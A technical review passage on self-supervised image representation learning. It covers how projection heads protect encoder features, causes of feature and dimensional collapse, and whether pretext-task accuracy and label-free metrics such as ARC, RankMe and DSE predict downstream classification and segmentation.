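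where $v$ is the direction in the input, and the second factor follows the same rule with the two swapped. Large factors therefore grow much faster than small ones. Suppose both layers start with a factor of 0.2 along one direction and 0.1 along another, and $v^\top X v$ is the same constant for both. By the time the larger factors have reached 1, the smaller ones have only reached about 0.115. The output scales each direction by the product of its two factors, so the weaker direction ends up with about 1% of the stronger one's scale, having started with 25%.

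On this account, how a linear projector rotates its input shouldn't matter, because the encoder's last layer lines up with the projector anyway. Only how strongly the projector scales each dimension should matter. The experiments supported this. A projector that could only rotate gave 52.2%, barely better than no projector, while one that could only rescale dimensions gave 60.2%, close to the 61.1% of an unrestricted linear projector. A fixed projector that passed on some of the dimensions and ignored the others did slightly better, at 62.7%.

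Jing and colleagues call this last version DirectCLR, because it amounts to having no projector and computing the loss on only some of the encoder's 2,048 outputs. The remaining outputs are still useful because a skip connection in the ResNet adds the last block's input to its output. The loss trains all channels of that input, and the skip connection carries them to the outputs that the loss leaves out. In effect, the last block acts as the projector. The nonlinear projector was still almost four points better than DirectCLR, and Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain why a nonlinear projector prevents collapse in the encoder.

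### A flatter projector and a better encoder

In *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, Cosentino, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) found that stronger augmentation made the encoder's output more useful for classification, even though the projector's weights used fewer dimensions. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100 with a linear projector that reduced the encoder's output from 512 numbers to 128. In the weakest setting, each crop kept at least 90% of the image and the colours hardly changed. In the strongest, crops could keep as little as 8% and the colour changes were ten times as large. If collapse harmed the encoder's representation, stronger augmentation should have made it worse.

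One explanation is that the projector can remove the differences between views, so the encoder doesn't have to. Let $v$ be the difference between the encoder's outputs for two views of one image. The projector makes the two views match if it maps $v$ to zero. Stronger augmentation produces larger differences, so mapping the directions in which they lie to zero improves the match more. In the accompanying experiments, the encoder's output spanned roughly all 512 dimensions before, during and after training.

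This fits with Jing and colleagues' results because the two collapses were in different layers. Their network without a projector classified badly because the layer that the probe read had collapsed, while Cosentino and colleagues' projector collapsed in a layer that nobody used afterwards. Cosentino and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that the projector's collapse caused the better encoder, though. Stronger cropping also makes views of different images more alike, which can help a network group images of one class whatever happens in the projector.

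### Features fade from layer to layer

In *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024) calculated exactly how much of each feature survives at each layer of a small model. Each input is a list of independent features, and feature $i$ is either $+\phi_i$ or $-\phi_i$. Augmentation gives feature $i$ a random sign with probability $\alpha_i$ and adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every feature. The network has two linear layers, the encoder and the projector, and training finds the smallest weights that minimise the spectral loss.

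Training then makes the two layers scale each feature equally, so a feature that the encoder multiplies by $\gamma_i$ reaches the projector's output multiplied by $\gamma_i^2$. Provided there are enough dimensions to keep the feature at all, its factor is

$$\gamma_i = \sqrt{\frac{(1-\alpha_i)\,\phi_i}{\phi_i^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

For example, an object's shape and colour might both be features of strength 1 with negligible noise. If the augmentation never changes shape but randomises the sign of colour 96% of the time, the encoder gives shape a weight of 1 and colour a weight of 0.2. Colour's weight is only 0.04 in the projector's output, so a probe trained on few labels will recover colour much more easily from the encoder's output.

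From this, Xue and colleagues derived three situations in which the encoder's output is better for a later task. The augmentation may disrupt the feature the task needs, the feature may be weak in the training data, or the feature may be too strong, because the formula also gives a small weight to features with a very large $\phi_i$.

The linear model can't explain features that are present in the encoder but absent from the projector's output, since a weight of zero in one layer means zero in the other. Xue and colleagues therefore added a threshold to each layer, so that only large enough signals pass. When the augmentation completely randomises a feature, training pushes the feature's weights down, because it only makes partners differ. Once the signal entering the projector falls below the threshold, the projector's output no longer depends on the feature, so the loss no longer reduces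 the feature's weight in the encoder. Xue and colleagues proved that, from suitable starting weights, the feature vanishes from the projector's output but keeps a weight above a fixed minimum in the encoder.

They tested this on a real network by adding handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 photographs and training a ResNet-18 with SimCLR. In each positive pair, one view kept its digit and the other lost it with a probability that they varied. They then trained a linear classifier to recognise plain handwritten digits from the frozen network's output. The classifier was always more accurate with the encoder's output than with the projector's, and the gap widened as the augmentation dropped more digits. In another comparison on these images, digit accuracy was 77.0% for a network trained without a projector and 97.3% for the encoder of a network trained with one.

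To test whether unequal weighting was responsible, they replaced the trained projector with a fixed one that divides the encoder's second output by a constant κ, the third by κ², and so on. The fixed projector also reached 97.3%. An untrained projector can therefore provide the benefit, at least on this task, as long as it weights the encoder's outputs unequally.

The same mechanism reduces the class collapse caused by training with labels. Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 with a supervised contrastive loss, then probed for the 100 original classes. Accuracy was 36.0% from the encoder's output and 25.7% from the projector's, but on the superclasses the two differed by less than two percentage points.

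### Flattening the directions of augmentation

*The Geometry of Projection Heads* describes the projector as a map that changes distances. If someone rotates a photograph by one degree, the encoder's output $z$ moves a little in some direction $v$. The Jacobian $J_h(z)$, the matrix of the projector's derivatives, gives the resulting movement of the projector's output, and the square of its length is $v^\top G(z)\,v$ with $G(z) = J_h(z)^\top J_h(z)$. If the projector is perfectly invariant to small rotations, then

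$$v^\top G(z)\,v = 0$$

for every direction $v$ in which continuous augmentations move the encoder's output. The projector squashes these directions to nothing and can leave the others intact. Its output then contains no information about small changes of the angle, even though its input does.

The proof applies the chain rule once, and the result is weaker than the paper's picture of a shielded encoder suggests. It assumes that the projector is invariant and that the encoder isn't. An invariant encoder would also satisfy the loss, and $v$ would then be zero. So the theorem shows where the information disappears if the projector removes it, but experiments are needed to test whether training produces this case.

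The paper tested the idea with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 by rotating images through a full circle and measuring how far the outputs spread.

| | ResNet-18, encoder | ResNet-18, projector | Vision transformer, encoder | Vision transformer, projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of one image's rotated views | 0.0225 | 0.0010 | 0.0109 | 0.000003 |
| Distance between class centres | 0.432 | 0.111 | 0.313 | 0.006 |
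| Linear probe's accuracy on the angle | 52.3% | 37.6% | 40.8% | 34.9% |

The spread of the rotated views shrank about 22-fold in the ResNet's projector and about 4,000-fold in the transformer's. Much of this was general shrinkage, because the distances between classes shrank too. The ratio of class distance to the distance between an image's rotated views rose only 1.22-fold in the ResNet and 1.14-fold in the transformer, which is less than the variation between images. A probe could still read the angle from the transformer's projector almost as well as from its encoder. In these networks the projector mostly weakened the angle signal, as in Xue and colleagues' linear model, and didn't remove it completely, as the theorem describes.

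The projector takes on the invariance in some published models but not in others. In DINO, which trains a network to match a slowly updated copy of itself, the projector shrank the spread caused by rotation about 1,300-fold and the spread caused by hue changes about 2,500-fold. In VICReg and Barlow Twins, whose losses penalize correlation between output dimensions, the projector left the spread at between about half and slightly more than its original size. It also made rotated or recoloured views less similar to the original than they were in the encoder's output, so the encoder was the more invariant part. The paper reasonably concludes that the projector absorbs whatever the loss requires, whether invariance or decorrelation.

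### Spreading, filtering and rearranging

The VICReg result is closer to the explanation in *Deciphering the Projection Head* (Ma, Hu and Wang, 2023). They argue that the projector mainly spreads images apart, which lets the encoder pull partners together. In a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the similarity between partners rose by 0.32 from the first to the last layer of the encoder, then fell by 0.21 across the projector as images spread out. SimSiam, which uses no negatives, showed the same pattern.

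Another measurement in the same paper is hard to reconcile with this. Under the training augmentations, the average similarity between partners rose from 0.82 in the encoder's output to 0.89 in the projector's, as the geometric account predicts. Both results could hold if similarity jumps at the projector's first layer, because the fall of 0.21 is measured from that layer.

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, propose that a good projector filters out whatever is irrelevant to the contrastive task. With $L$ for the labels of the later task, $E$ for the encoder's output, $P$ for the projector's and $T$ for the contrastive target, their main result can be written as

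$$I(L;E) \;\ge\; I(L;T) - \big[\,I(E;P) - I(E;T)\,\big]$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Because a larger $I(E;P)$ lowers the right-hand side, they advise making the projector pass on less. The inequality gives weak support for that. In their model the target depends on the images only through the projector's output, so the difference in brackets is never negative, and the right-hand side is never more than $I(L;T)$. But under the same model $I(L;E)$ is at least $I(L;T)$ for any projector, because processing can't add information. A tighter projector therefore doesn't raise the guarantee above what already holds.

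The experiments are better evidence. Ouyang and colleagues restricted the projector in several ways, for example by letting only its most strongly activated hidden units pass on a signal. This raised SimCLR's probe accuracy from 58.1% to 62.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 67.4% to 68.5% on 100 ImageNet classes. As they tightened the restriction, accuracy rose and then fell, so a projector can also filter too much.

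Besides filtering features, the projector captures which objects tend to occur together, according to *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Aubret, Triesch and Teulière, 2026). Using a pretrained classifier, they estimated that about 15% of ImageNet crop pairs show different things, such as a mug and some food. Matching such crops should teach a network which objects occur together. To test this, they cut single objects out of their photographs, passed them through published models and checked whether objects that often share a scene had similar representations. Similarity usually matched co-occurrence best in a layer inside the projector. For DINO and object pairs counted in the COCO photographs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.09 in the encoder's output and 0.33 in the projector's second layer.

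A layer can't add information about its input, but it can make existing information easier to recover by comparing vectors. Vectors from the encoder were better for identifying an object's category, while those from the projector's inner layers were better for identifying the objects it usually appears with. The projector's final layer tended to be poor for both. The best layer therefore depends on the later task. Discarding the whole projector is a good default for classification, but other tasks may do better with one of its inner layers.

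### When the protection fails

In Xue and colleagues' threshold model, the encoder keeps a useless feature only because nothing removes it. They proved that with weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight a little at each update, the randomised feature eventually disappears from the encoder too. In the digit experiment, with the digit always missing from one view, stronger weight decay reduced the encoder's advantage and eventually made the encoder's output worse than the projector's.

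They argue that ordinary weight decay settings are harmless, since a decay of one part in a million shrinks an unused weight by only about one part in 10,000 over 100 epochs. That estimate applies the decay once per epoch, rather than at every update. Training on ImageNet with batches of 4,096 takes about 30,000 updates in 100 epochs, so with a learning rate of 1 the weight would shrink by closer to 3%. This is still small, but it increases with longer training, higher learning rates and stronger decay.

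Linear projectors protect the encoder's features less than nonlinear projectors do. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* shows that, with weight decay and enough training, the encoder loses every dimension that a linear projector ignores. If the projector has 128 outputs, the encoder ends up with at most 128 useful dimensions. Cosentino and colleagues' encoder kept about 512 dimensions with a 128-output linear projector, but their weight decay was only 10⁻⁶, so training may have stopped long before the encoder lost the other dimensions.

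Even an ordinary nonlinear projector only partly protects the encoder from losing features. In Rusak and colleagues' CIFAR-10 encoder, trained with InfoNCE, probes detected colour alterations little better than chance.

Without a projector, the collapse moves into the end of the encoder. In *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026) trained SimCLR with and without a projector on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 100 ImageNet classes, and measured how much each dimension varied in the encoder's last two layers. Without a projector, the last layer collapsed on all three datasets, while variation in the layer before it was almost the same as with a projector. With a projector, the low-variation dimensions appeared in the projector's last layer instead. Similarly, in the rotation network of Gidaris and colleagues, which had no projector,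 object classes were much easier to read from the second block than from the fifth.

They tested this diagnosis on networks trained without a projector. A penalty that kept the last layer's weights from shrinking raised accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes from 45.8% to 46.8%. The same kind of penalty on every layer lowered it to 44.7%. The gain is small, but the comparison supports their view that the earlier layers didn't need repair.

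We can therefore infer little about the encoder from a collapsed projector output. Suppose the encoder outputs one number for shape and one for colour, both varying from image to image, and the projector multiplies them by 1 and 0. The projector's output has lost a dimension, but a probe on the encoder's output can still use colour to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. If the encoder had instead given every image the same colour value, the projector's output would look the same, but no probe could recover the colour. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring the encoder's output. Manna and colleagues prove for linear layers that a dimension can vanish from the output even though every earlier layer uses all of its dimensions.

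## What can training accuracy on the pretext task reveal about lost features?

Pretext training accuracy is a useful sign that a network is losing class features only in special cases, because a network can often solve the pretext task with or without the features that a later classifier needs. It would otherwise be a convenient warning, since it needs no labels and most training programs already record it.

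### What a high score means

Near-perfect accuracy shows that the network is expressive enough to fit the task. Supervised classifiers develop neural collapse at this stage, so this is also when to expect it in a self-supervised network. But accuracy doesn't measure collapse. A view counts as correct if its partner has a higher similarity than every negative, whether the partner and closest negative are at 0.51 and 0.50 or at 0.99 and −0.2. So two networks can both reach 100% accuracy even if one has shrunk each image's views to a point and the other has left them spread out. Distinguishing them requires a measure of the spread, such as CDNV.

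The features a collapsed network loses depend on its pretext task. A rotation-prediction network whose features collapsed to four points, one for each rotation, would have perfect pretext accuracy, but no probe could recognise the objects from those features.

This combination can't occur with contrastive matching or instance classification, because a network can't tell images apart after merging them. Suppose a network mapped the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 to ten points, one for each class. A probe would make no mistakes, but instance classification would be correct for only 10 of the 50,000 images, or 0.02%. In contrastive batches of 256 images, each partner would tie with about 51 views of other images, so accuracy would be about 2%. High contrastive accuracy therefore rules out wholesale merging of images at the layer where the loss acts.

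A network can reach high training accuracy on the pretext task and still lose features it doesn't need for that task. On Chen, Luo and Li's images with 20 random bits, a network that output only those bits would correctly match 99.98% of views in batches of 256 images, but its representation would contain nothing about the picture.

### The ceiling set by shared views

If two images can produce the same view, no network can know which of them it came from, and the best answer is the likelier source. In instance classification, the highest accuracy that any network can reach on freshly drawn views is

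$$\text{ceiling} = \sum_v \max_i P(i)\,P(v \mid i)$$

where $P(i)$ is the probability that the program draws image $i$, and $P(v \mid i)$ is the probability that it then makes view $v$. In the earlier example, where images a and b share one view and c and d another, the ceiling is 75%. Neither longer training nor a larger network can raise it.

If the network merged all views of images a and b into one representation, and all views of c and d into another, it would have to guess on every view, and its accuracy would be 50%. In this example, a score between 50% and 75% could therefore be a sign of partial merging. With real photographs, nobody knows the highest possible accuracy, so a score of 75% might be that maximum or a sign that the network has merged many images.

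Contrastive accuracy has a higher ceiling than instance classification accuracy because a shared view causes confusion only if both images are in the same batch. Suppose every CIFAR-10 training image shares half of its draws with exactly one other image. Instance classification accuracy then can't exceed 75%. But in a batch of 256 images, the other image is present only about 0.5% of the time, so contrastive accuracy can still exceed 99%. A near-perfect contrastive score is therefore weaker evidence that images don't share views.

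Accuracy on rotation prediction is limited for a different reason, which is that some pictures have no natural upright position. Wallace and Hariharan (2020), in *Extending and Analyzing Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains*, suspected that this makes the task unsolvable on close-up photographs of textures and microscope images of cells, except through accidental cues in the data.

### Finding out why a score is low

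Low training accuracy can come from shared views, a network that is too weak or too little training. If accuracy is still rising when training stops, the first step is to train longer. Once it levels off, the next step is to train a larger network on the same kind of views. Suppose a ResNet-18 levels off at 80% in instance classification. If a ResNet-50 reaches 97%, the smaller network was too weak. If the ResNet-50 levels off at 81%, the views are probably ambiguous, and milder crops should raise both networks' accuracy sharply. Milder crops also make the task easier for a weak network, so trying them is informative only after the larger network has not helped.

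Accuracy should be measured on fresh augmentations. Training usually draws new crops in every epoch, but a program could store a fixed set of altered copies to save time. If a shared view is stored only as a copy of image a, the network can learn to label it "a" every time and score above the ceiling on the stored copies. When that view is newly drawn, the label would be right half the time. A large gap between accuracy on stored and fresh views points to memorised copies. Saunshi and colleagues measured their 99.5% accuracy on new views, so memorised copies can't explain it.

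Another test is to run the pretext task on images from outside the training set. Contrastive matching and rotation prediction work on any image, so a network that does well on its training images and badly on others has learned to recognise particular images. An instance classifier has no class for a new image, but one can still check whether a view's nearest neighbour is another view of the same image.

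These tests can show that images share views, but not whether the images belong to the same class. The accuracy ceiling is the same whether an image of a dog shares a crop with an image of another dog or of a ship. Telling these cases apart requires labels for the images that the network confuses.

### Does the score follow classification accuracy?

The most favourable evidence comes from DIET, which gives every training image its own class. Balestriero plotted the final training loss of many networks, including ResNets and vision transformers, against the accuracy of a linear probe on test images from CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and 100 ImageNet classes. The two were strongly related, so DIET's loss could help choose between networks without labels.

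The relationship held only between networks trained with the same label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct image below 100% and spreads the rest over all images. With 50,000 training images and the smoothing of 0.8 that Balestriero mostly used, the lowest possible loss is about 9.2, compared with 0 without smoothing. Two networks with equally good features can therefore have very different losses.

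All the networks in these plots also trained with the same augmentations. In a separate test on TinyImageNet, a ResNet-34 reached 32.9% with only crops and flips, and 45.6% after Balestriero added colour changes. Colour changes usually make an image's source harder to identify, so the loss would tend to rise as the features improved, and comparing losses could favour the worse network.

Longer training didn't damage class features in these experiments. It raised the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 62.9% to 63.8% for a ResNet-18 and from 70.3% to 71.4% for a ResNet-101. ImageNet is harder for DIET because DIET's last layer needs one output per training image. Balestriero trained on 400,000 of the ImageNet images and reached at most 44.9%, against 64% to 72% for standard self-supervised methods. The plots of loss against accuracy don't include ImageNet.

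Rodas, Montesino and colleagues (2025), in *DIET-CP*, used the same loss to continue training published image models on about 1,000 unlabelled images from a new field. They scored a linear probe with F1, which combines the share of a class's members that the probe finds with the share of its answers that are right. With the same settings throughout, DINOv3's average F1 rose from 74.8 to 79.2 over nine sets of medical images, but its F1 fell from 61.0 to 48.6 on photographs of aircraft and from 77.6 to 69.0 on photographs of food. One possible reason for the drops is that a network can tell 1,000 photographs apart without the fine details that separate similar aircraft. Rodas and colleagues' list of future work includes a way to predict, without labels, when the method helps.

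Wallace and Hariharan trained a separate ResNet-26 for each pretext task on each of 16 datasets, including photographs, symbols, satellite pictures and medical images, and found mixed results. On the symbol datasets, rotation accuracy on test images was almost perfectly correlated with classification accuracy. They argue that this happens when solving the pretext task requires recognising the class. For example, a network can hardly tell which way up a traffic sign is without knowing which sign it is, but a bird's posture shows its orientation whatever the species. In the rotation network's representation, the nearest neighbours of a bird photograph showed birds in the same pose but with completely different colours.

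They tested this idea by training rotation networks on only half of a dataset's classes and measuring rotation accuracy on all of them. If a network does equally well on classes it hasn't seen, its solution doesn't depend on the class. As they predicted, rotation networks that did worse on unseen classes tended to produce better classifiers. The same test failed for jigsaw puzzles, where a network must identify how nine pieces of an image were shuffled. For instance classification, the pretext loss had no significant correlation with classification accuracy across the datasets.

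Networks with high pretext accuracy sometimes learned very poor features. On microscope images of colon cancer tissue, a network identified the rotation of 95% of test images, yet a linear classifier on its features was less than 60% accurate. A linear classifier on an untrained network's features was 79% accurate. Wallace and Hariharan think the network had found an irrelevant cue to the angle. On handwritten characters from many alphabets, a jigsaw network identified 77% of the arrangements, but only about a quarter of the characters could be identified from its features.

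In the same experiments, Wallace and Hariharan used pretext training accuracy as a stopping rule. They had noticed that accuracy on validation images fluctuated as the networks overfitted, so they stopped training at 98% accuracy on the training images and compared this with training for the full 120 epochs.

| Classification accuracy | Rotation, stopped at 98% | Rotation, full training | Jigsaw, stopped at 98% | Jigsaw, full training |
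|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 37% | 19% | 24% |
| Satellite pictures | 70% | 58% | 57% | 53% |
| Handwritten characters | 46% | 54% | 18% | 24% |
| Pedestrians | 87% | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Colon cancer tissue | 57% | 61% | 79% | 78% |

Across the 16 datasets, stopping early helped rotation on eight and hurt it on seven, with an average gain of 0.4 points. It helped jigsaw on seven and hurt it on six, with an average loss of one point. If fitting the task beyond 98% training accuracy regularly destroyed class features, stopping there should have helped much more consistently. Stopping early may also have changed more than the degree of fit, because the learning rate dropped at epochs 80 and 100, and a network that stopped sooner never trained at the lower rates.

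Wen, Feofanov and Zhang (2024), in *Measuring Pre-training Data Quality without Labels for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested whether contrastive accuracy predicts classification accuracy after fine-tuning on time series, such as sensor readings. They measured contrastive accuracy as the share of series for which the projector places one view closest to the other view of the same series. They trained a transformer on between 10% and 100% of one large dataset, then measured contrastive accuracy on the whole dataset. They also fine-tuned the network on 127 other datasets and averaged its classification accuracy over them. Both accuracies rose as the share of training data grew.

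In a second experiment, they added new datasets to the training data and compared the change in contrastive accuracy with the change in classification accuracy on 116 datasets. The two changes were again positively correlated. Both experiments kept the network and augmentations the same and varied only the training data, so contrastive accuracy indicated how well that data covered other series. A network that discards any information that cropping changes could still have high contrastive accuracy.

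None of these studies directly tests whether pretext training accuracy is a sign of feature collapse. Balestriero studied the loss, Wallace and Hariharan used accuracy to decide when to stop training, and Wen and colleagues used it to compare training data. A direct test would keep the data and network fixed, save copies of the network at different pretext accuracies and measure how well a probe reads particular features, such as colour or shape, from each. Robinson and colleagues came close to this test, but they compared losses instead of accuracies. They found that when contrastive loss was lower, colour could be read out better and shape worse.

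### Better at classification, worse at segmentation

A network can also lose features while its pretext loss and classification accuracy both improve. Segmentation, which labels every part of an image, depends on representations of small patches, whereas classification usually relies on one representation of the whole image. Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class by the area that either covers, then averages over classes.

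*Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested saved copies of networks from sixteen self-supervised methods. As training went on, the loss converged and classification improved, but segmentation got worse late in training with every method. The scores below are for linear segmentation on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of labelled photographs.

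| Method | Best mIoU during training | mIoU at the end |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 51.1 | 5.9 |
| DINO | 57.1 | 45.8 |
| BYOL | 52.1 | 45.4 |
| MAE | 49.2 | 47.9 |
| VICReg | 53.0 | 52.7 |

The damage ranges from negligible to almost total, and it also affected MAE, which doesn't match views. A mismatch between training and test data can't fully explain it, because segmentation still fell by 4.0 points from its peak when Dai and colleagues trained and tested DINO on the same dataset. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss gave a result one point worse, on average, than keeping the last checkpoint, while choosing with labels gave a result 3.6 points better.

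The cause differed between methods. The patch representations underwent dimensional collapse in MoCo v3, while in DINO they kept their dimensions but patches from different classes became harder to separate.

*DINOv3* (2025) reports the same decline in a much larger network, which has 6.7 billion weights and was trained mostly on 1.7 billion images. Its accuracy on ImageNet kept rising throughout training, but its segmentation performance peaked at about 200,000 steps and then fell below its early level. At 200,000 steps, comparing one patch with all the others gave a smooth, well-localised pattern of similarity. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches had also become similar to it, and the patches had grown more like the representation of the whole image. This is feature collapse among the patches of an image, because patches that show different things drift towards the same representation.

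The remedy is called Gram anchoring. Let each row of the matrix $X_S$ be the representation of one patch, scaled to length 1, in the network being trained, and let $X_G$ be the same for a copy saved earlier in training. Every entry of $X_S X_S^\top$ is then the cosine similarity between two patches. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables of similarities. It keeps the pattern of similarities close to the earlier one but leaves the representations free to move. The developers switched it on after a million steps, and segmentation improved markedly within the next 10,000. The loss that matches whole images hardly changed during this repair, so it couldn't have served as a measure of the damage. Copies saved at 100,000 or 200,000 steps worked about equally well as anchors,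 but one saved at a million steps made the results worse. The remedy therefore requires knowing roughly when the decline began.

Later work has adopted the method. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tumour tissue, was trained for 20,000 further steps with a copy from step 200,000 as its anchor. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the benefit depends on the size of the network and on the features used as the anchor. With an anchor from a DINO network, a medium-sized vision transformer became much better at matching corresponding points across views, but how well appearance could be read from its patches changed little. In a larger transformer, appearance became easier to read from the deep layers, but matching didn't improve consistently. Keeping the similarities within one view doesn't guarantee that details such as colour remain readable,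 so these have to be measured separately.

### Other checks that need no labels

Average Relative Confusion, or ARC, is the check closest to pretext accuracy. Wang and colleagues made several views of each image and measured the share of views whose nearest neighbour is a view of a different image. They call this share the Average Confusion Ratio (ACR), so 1 − ACR is the network's accuracy at a nearest-neighbour version of the pretext task. ARC compares this accuracy before and after training:

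$$\text{ARC} = \frac{1 - \text{ACR}_{\text{after}}}{1 - \text{ACR}_{\text{before}}}$$

Dividing is useful because the final accuracy alone was misleading. Networks trained with very weak and with moderate augmentations both ended with almost perfect accuracy on the pretext task, but the first classified poorly and the second classified well. With very weak augmentations, confusion was low before training and soon fell to zero, whereas with moderate augmentations it started higher and fell gradually to zero.

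If an untrained network matches 95% of weakly augmented views correctly and training raises this to 100%, ARC is only 1.05. If accuracy rises from 20% to 95% with moderate augmentations, ARC is 4.75. If it rises from 10% to 25% with very strong augmentations, ARC is 2.5. ARC is highest when views overlap at first but the network learns to match them.

The 2025 version by Zhang and colleagues applies a stricter test, which counts a view as confused if any view of another image is closer to it than the farthest view of its own image. One odd view can therefore make an image look confused with an unrelated one, as when an extreme crop of a car resembles a horse. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also propose a version that replaces the largest and smallest distances with other statistics.

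Other checks measure how many dimensions the representations use. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, put the projector's outputs for 25,600 images in a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how far the points extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. RankMe is then

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

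RankMe is 2 if two directions have equal singular values and the rest are zero, and about 1.75 if the two values are 3 and 1. Garrido and colleagues found that a high RankMe was necessary for good classification but not sufficient. They advise comparing only runs of the same method, because methods differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

Li, Efros and Pathak (2022), in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, used singular values to study SimSiam, a method that matches views of an image without negative pairs. They trained a ResNet-18 on between 1% and 100% of ImageNet, for the same number of steps each time. Nearest-neighbour classification was best with 5% of the data and then got worse, although the loss on validation images kept falling as the training set grew. From 10% of the data upwards, the loss was almost the same on training and validation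 images, so measuring the loss on new images would not have revealed the drop in classification accuracy.

The cause was partial dimensional collapse in networks that were too small for their data. Collapse makes one view easier to predict from another, so it lowers SimSiam's loss while it removes information. Li and colleagues measured it with

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\sum_{j \le i}\sigma_j}{\sum_{k}\sigma_k}$$

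where the $d$ singular values run from largest to smallest. It is about 0.5 if all of them are equal and 1 if only one is above zero. Neither this number nor the loss alone predicted a linear probe's accuracy well, but the two together did. The prediction formula came from the same 22 networks that it was then scored on, so its success on other methods is uncertain. A different order of training data also reduced the collapse. Mixing ordinary repeated passes with training on a stream of new images raised a ResNet-18's probe accuracy by as much as 18 points.

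Clustering provides a different kind of check. In *Label-free Monitoring of Self-Supervised Learning Progress*, Xu, Lowe and Trappenberg (2024) grouped test images with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. They ran it once with as many clusters as classes and once with twice as many, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. If the images form distinct groups, the two runs should produce related clusters.

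For patches, Dai and colleagues combined both ideas in a score called DSE. It takes the average distance from a patch to the nearest other cluster centre, subtracts the spread inside clusters and adds a multiple of the effective number of dimensions. A network scores well if its patches form compact, separate groups and use many dimensions. Keeping the saved copies with the highest peaks in DSE improved mIoU by 3.0 points on average. Selecting copies with labels improved it by 3.6 points but took about a hundred times as much computing time.

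| Check | Where researchers tested it | Agreement with later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | SimCLR and BYOL with varying crop strength, on three image datasets | Rose and fell with classification accuracy |
| RankMe | 110 ResNet-50 networks, five methods, 11 datasets | Higher values usually went with better classification within a method |
| SimSiam's loss and AUC | 22 networks trained on ImageNet | Explained 6% (loss), 21% (AUC) and 95% (both) of the variation in probe accuracy |
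| Clustering agreement | Saved copies during training on CIFAR-100 | Correlation of 0.90 for SimCLR, 0.61 for MoCo v2 and −0.71 for SimSiam |
| RankMe on patches | Saved copies from sixteen methods, segmentation | Average rank correlation of 0.24 |
| DSE on patches | The same copies | Average rank correlation of 0.57, but 0.00 for DINO on one dataset |

The original version of RankMe, applied to whole-image representations, had an average rank correlation of −0.08 with segmentation performance, so a check that works for one task can be useless for another.

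All these checks use only the positions of the points and information about which views or patches come from the same image. If dogs and cats swapped places, as in the square example where two networks had the same loss, every check would give the same result, but the probe's accuracy would fall. Label-free checks can therefore work only because trained networks tend to place similar images near one another, and the checks can't confirm that they do.

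### Combining pretext and probe accuracy

A linear probe trained on even a few hundred labelled images can supply the missing information. In the table below, pretext accuracy is high if it is close to the level expected for the task, and probe accuracy is high if it is close to that of a similar network trained with labels. The next tests start with the easiest way to separate the likely causes.

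| Pretext training accuracy | Probe accuracy | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The network fits the task and keeps the features that these labels need. It may still have lost others. | Probe for colour, orientation and finer classes, and test patches on segmentation. |
| High | Low | The network uses a shortcut, the augmentations remove the class feature, or the images are scattered without regard to class. | Probe earlier layers to see whether the feature survives there. Then remove the suspected shortcut or change the augmentation that alters the feature. |
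| Low | High | Images share views mostly within classes, or the task has many similar candidates. | Look up the labels of the images that the network confuses. If they usually match, the low score does no harm to this task. |
| Low, and still rising | Low | Too little training. | Train longer and repeat both measurements. |
| Low, and level | Low | The network is too weak, or images of different classes share views. | Train a larger network on the same views. If accuracy stays low, use milder augmentations and check whether both scores rise. |
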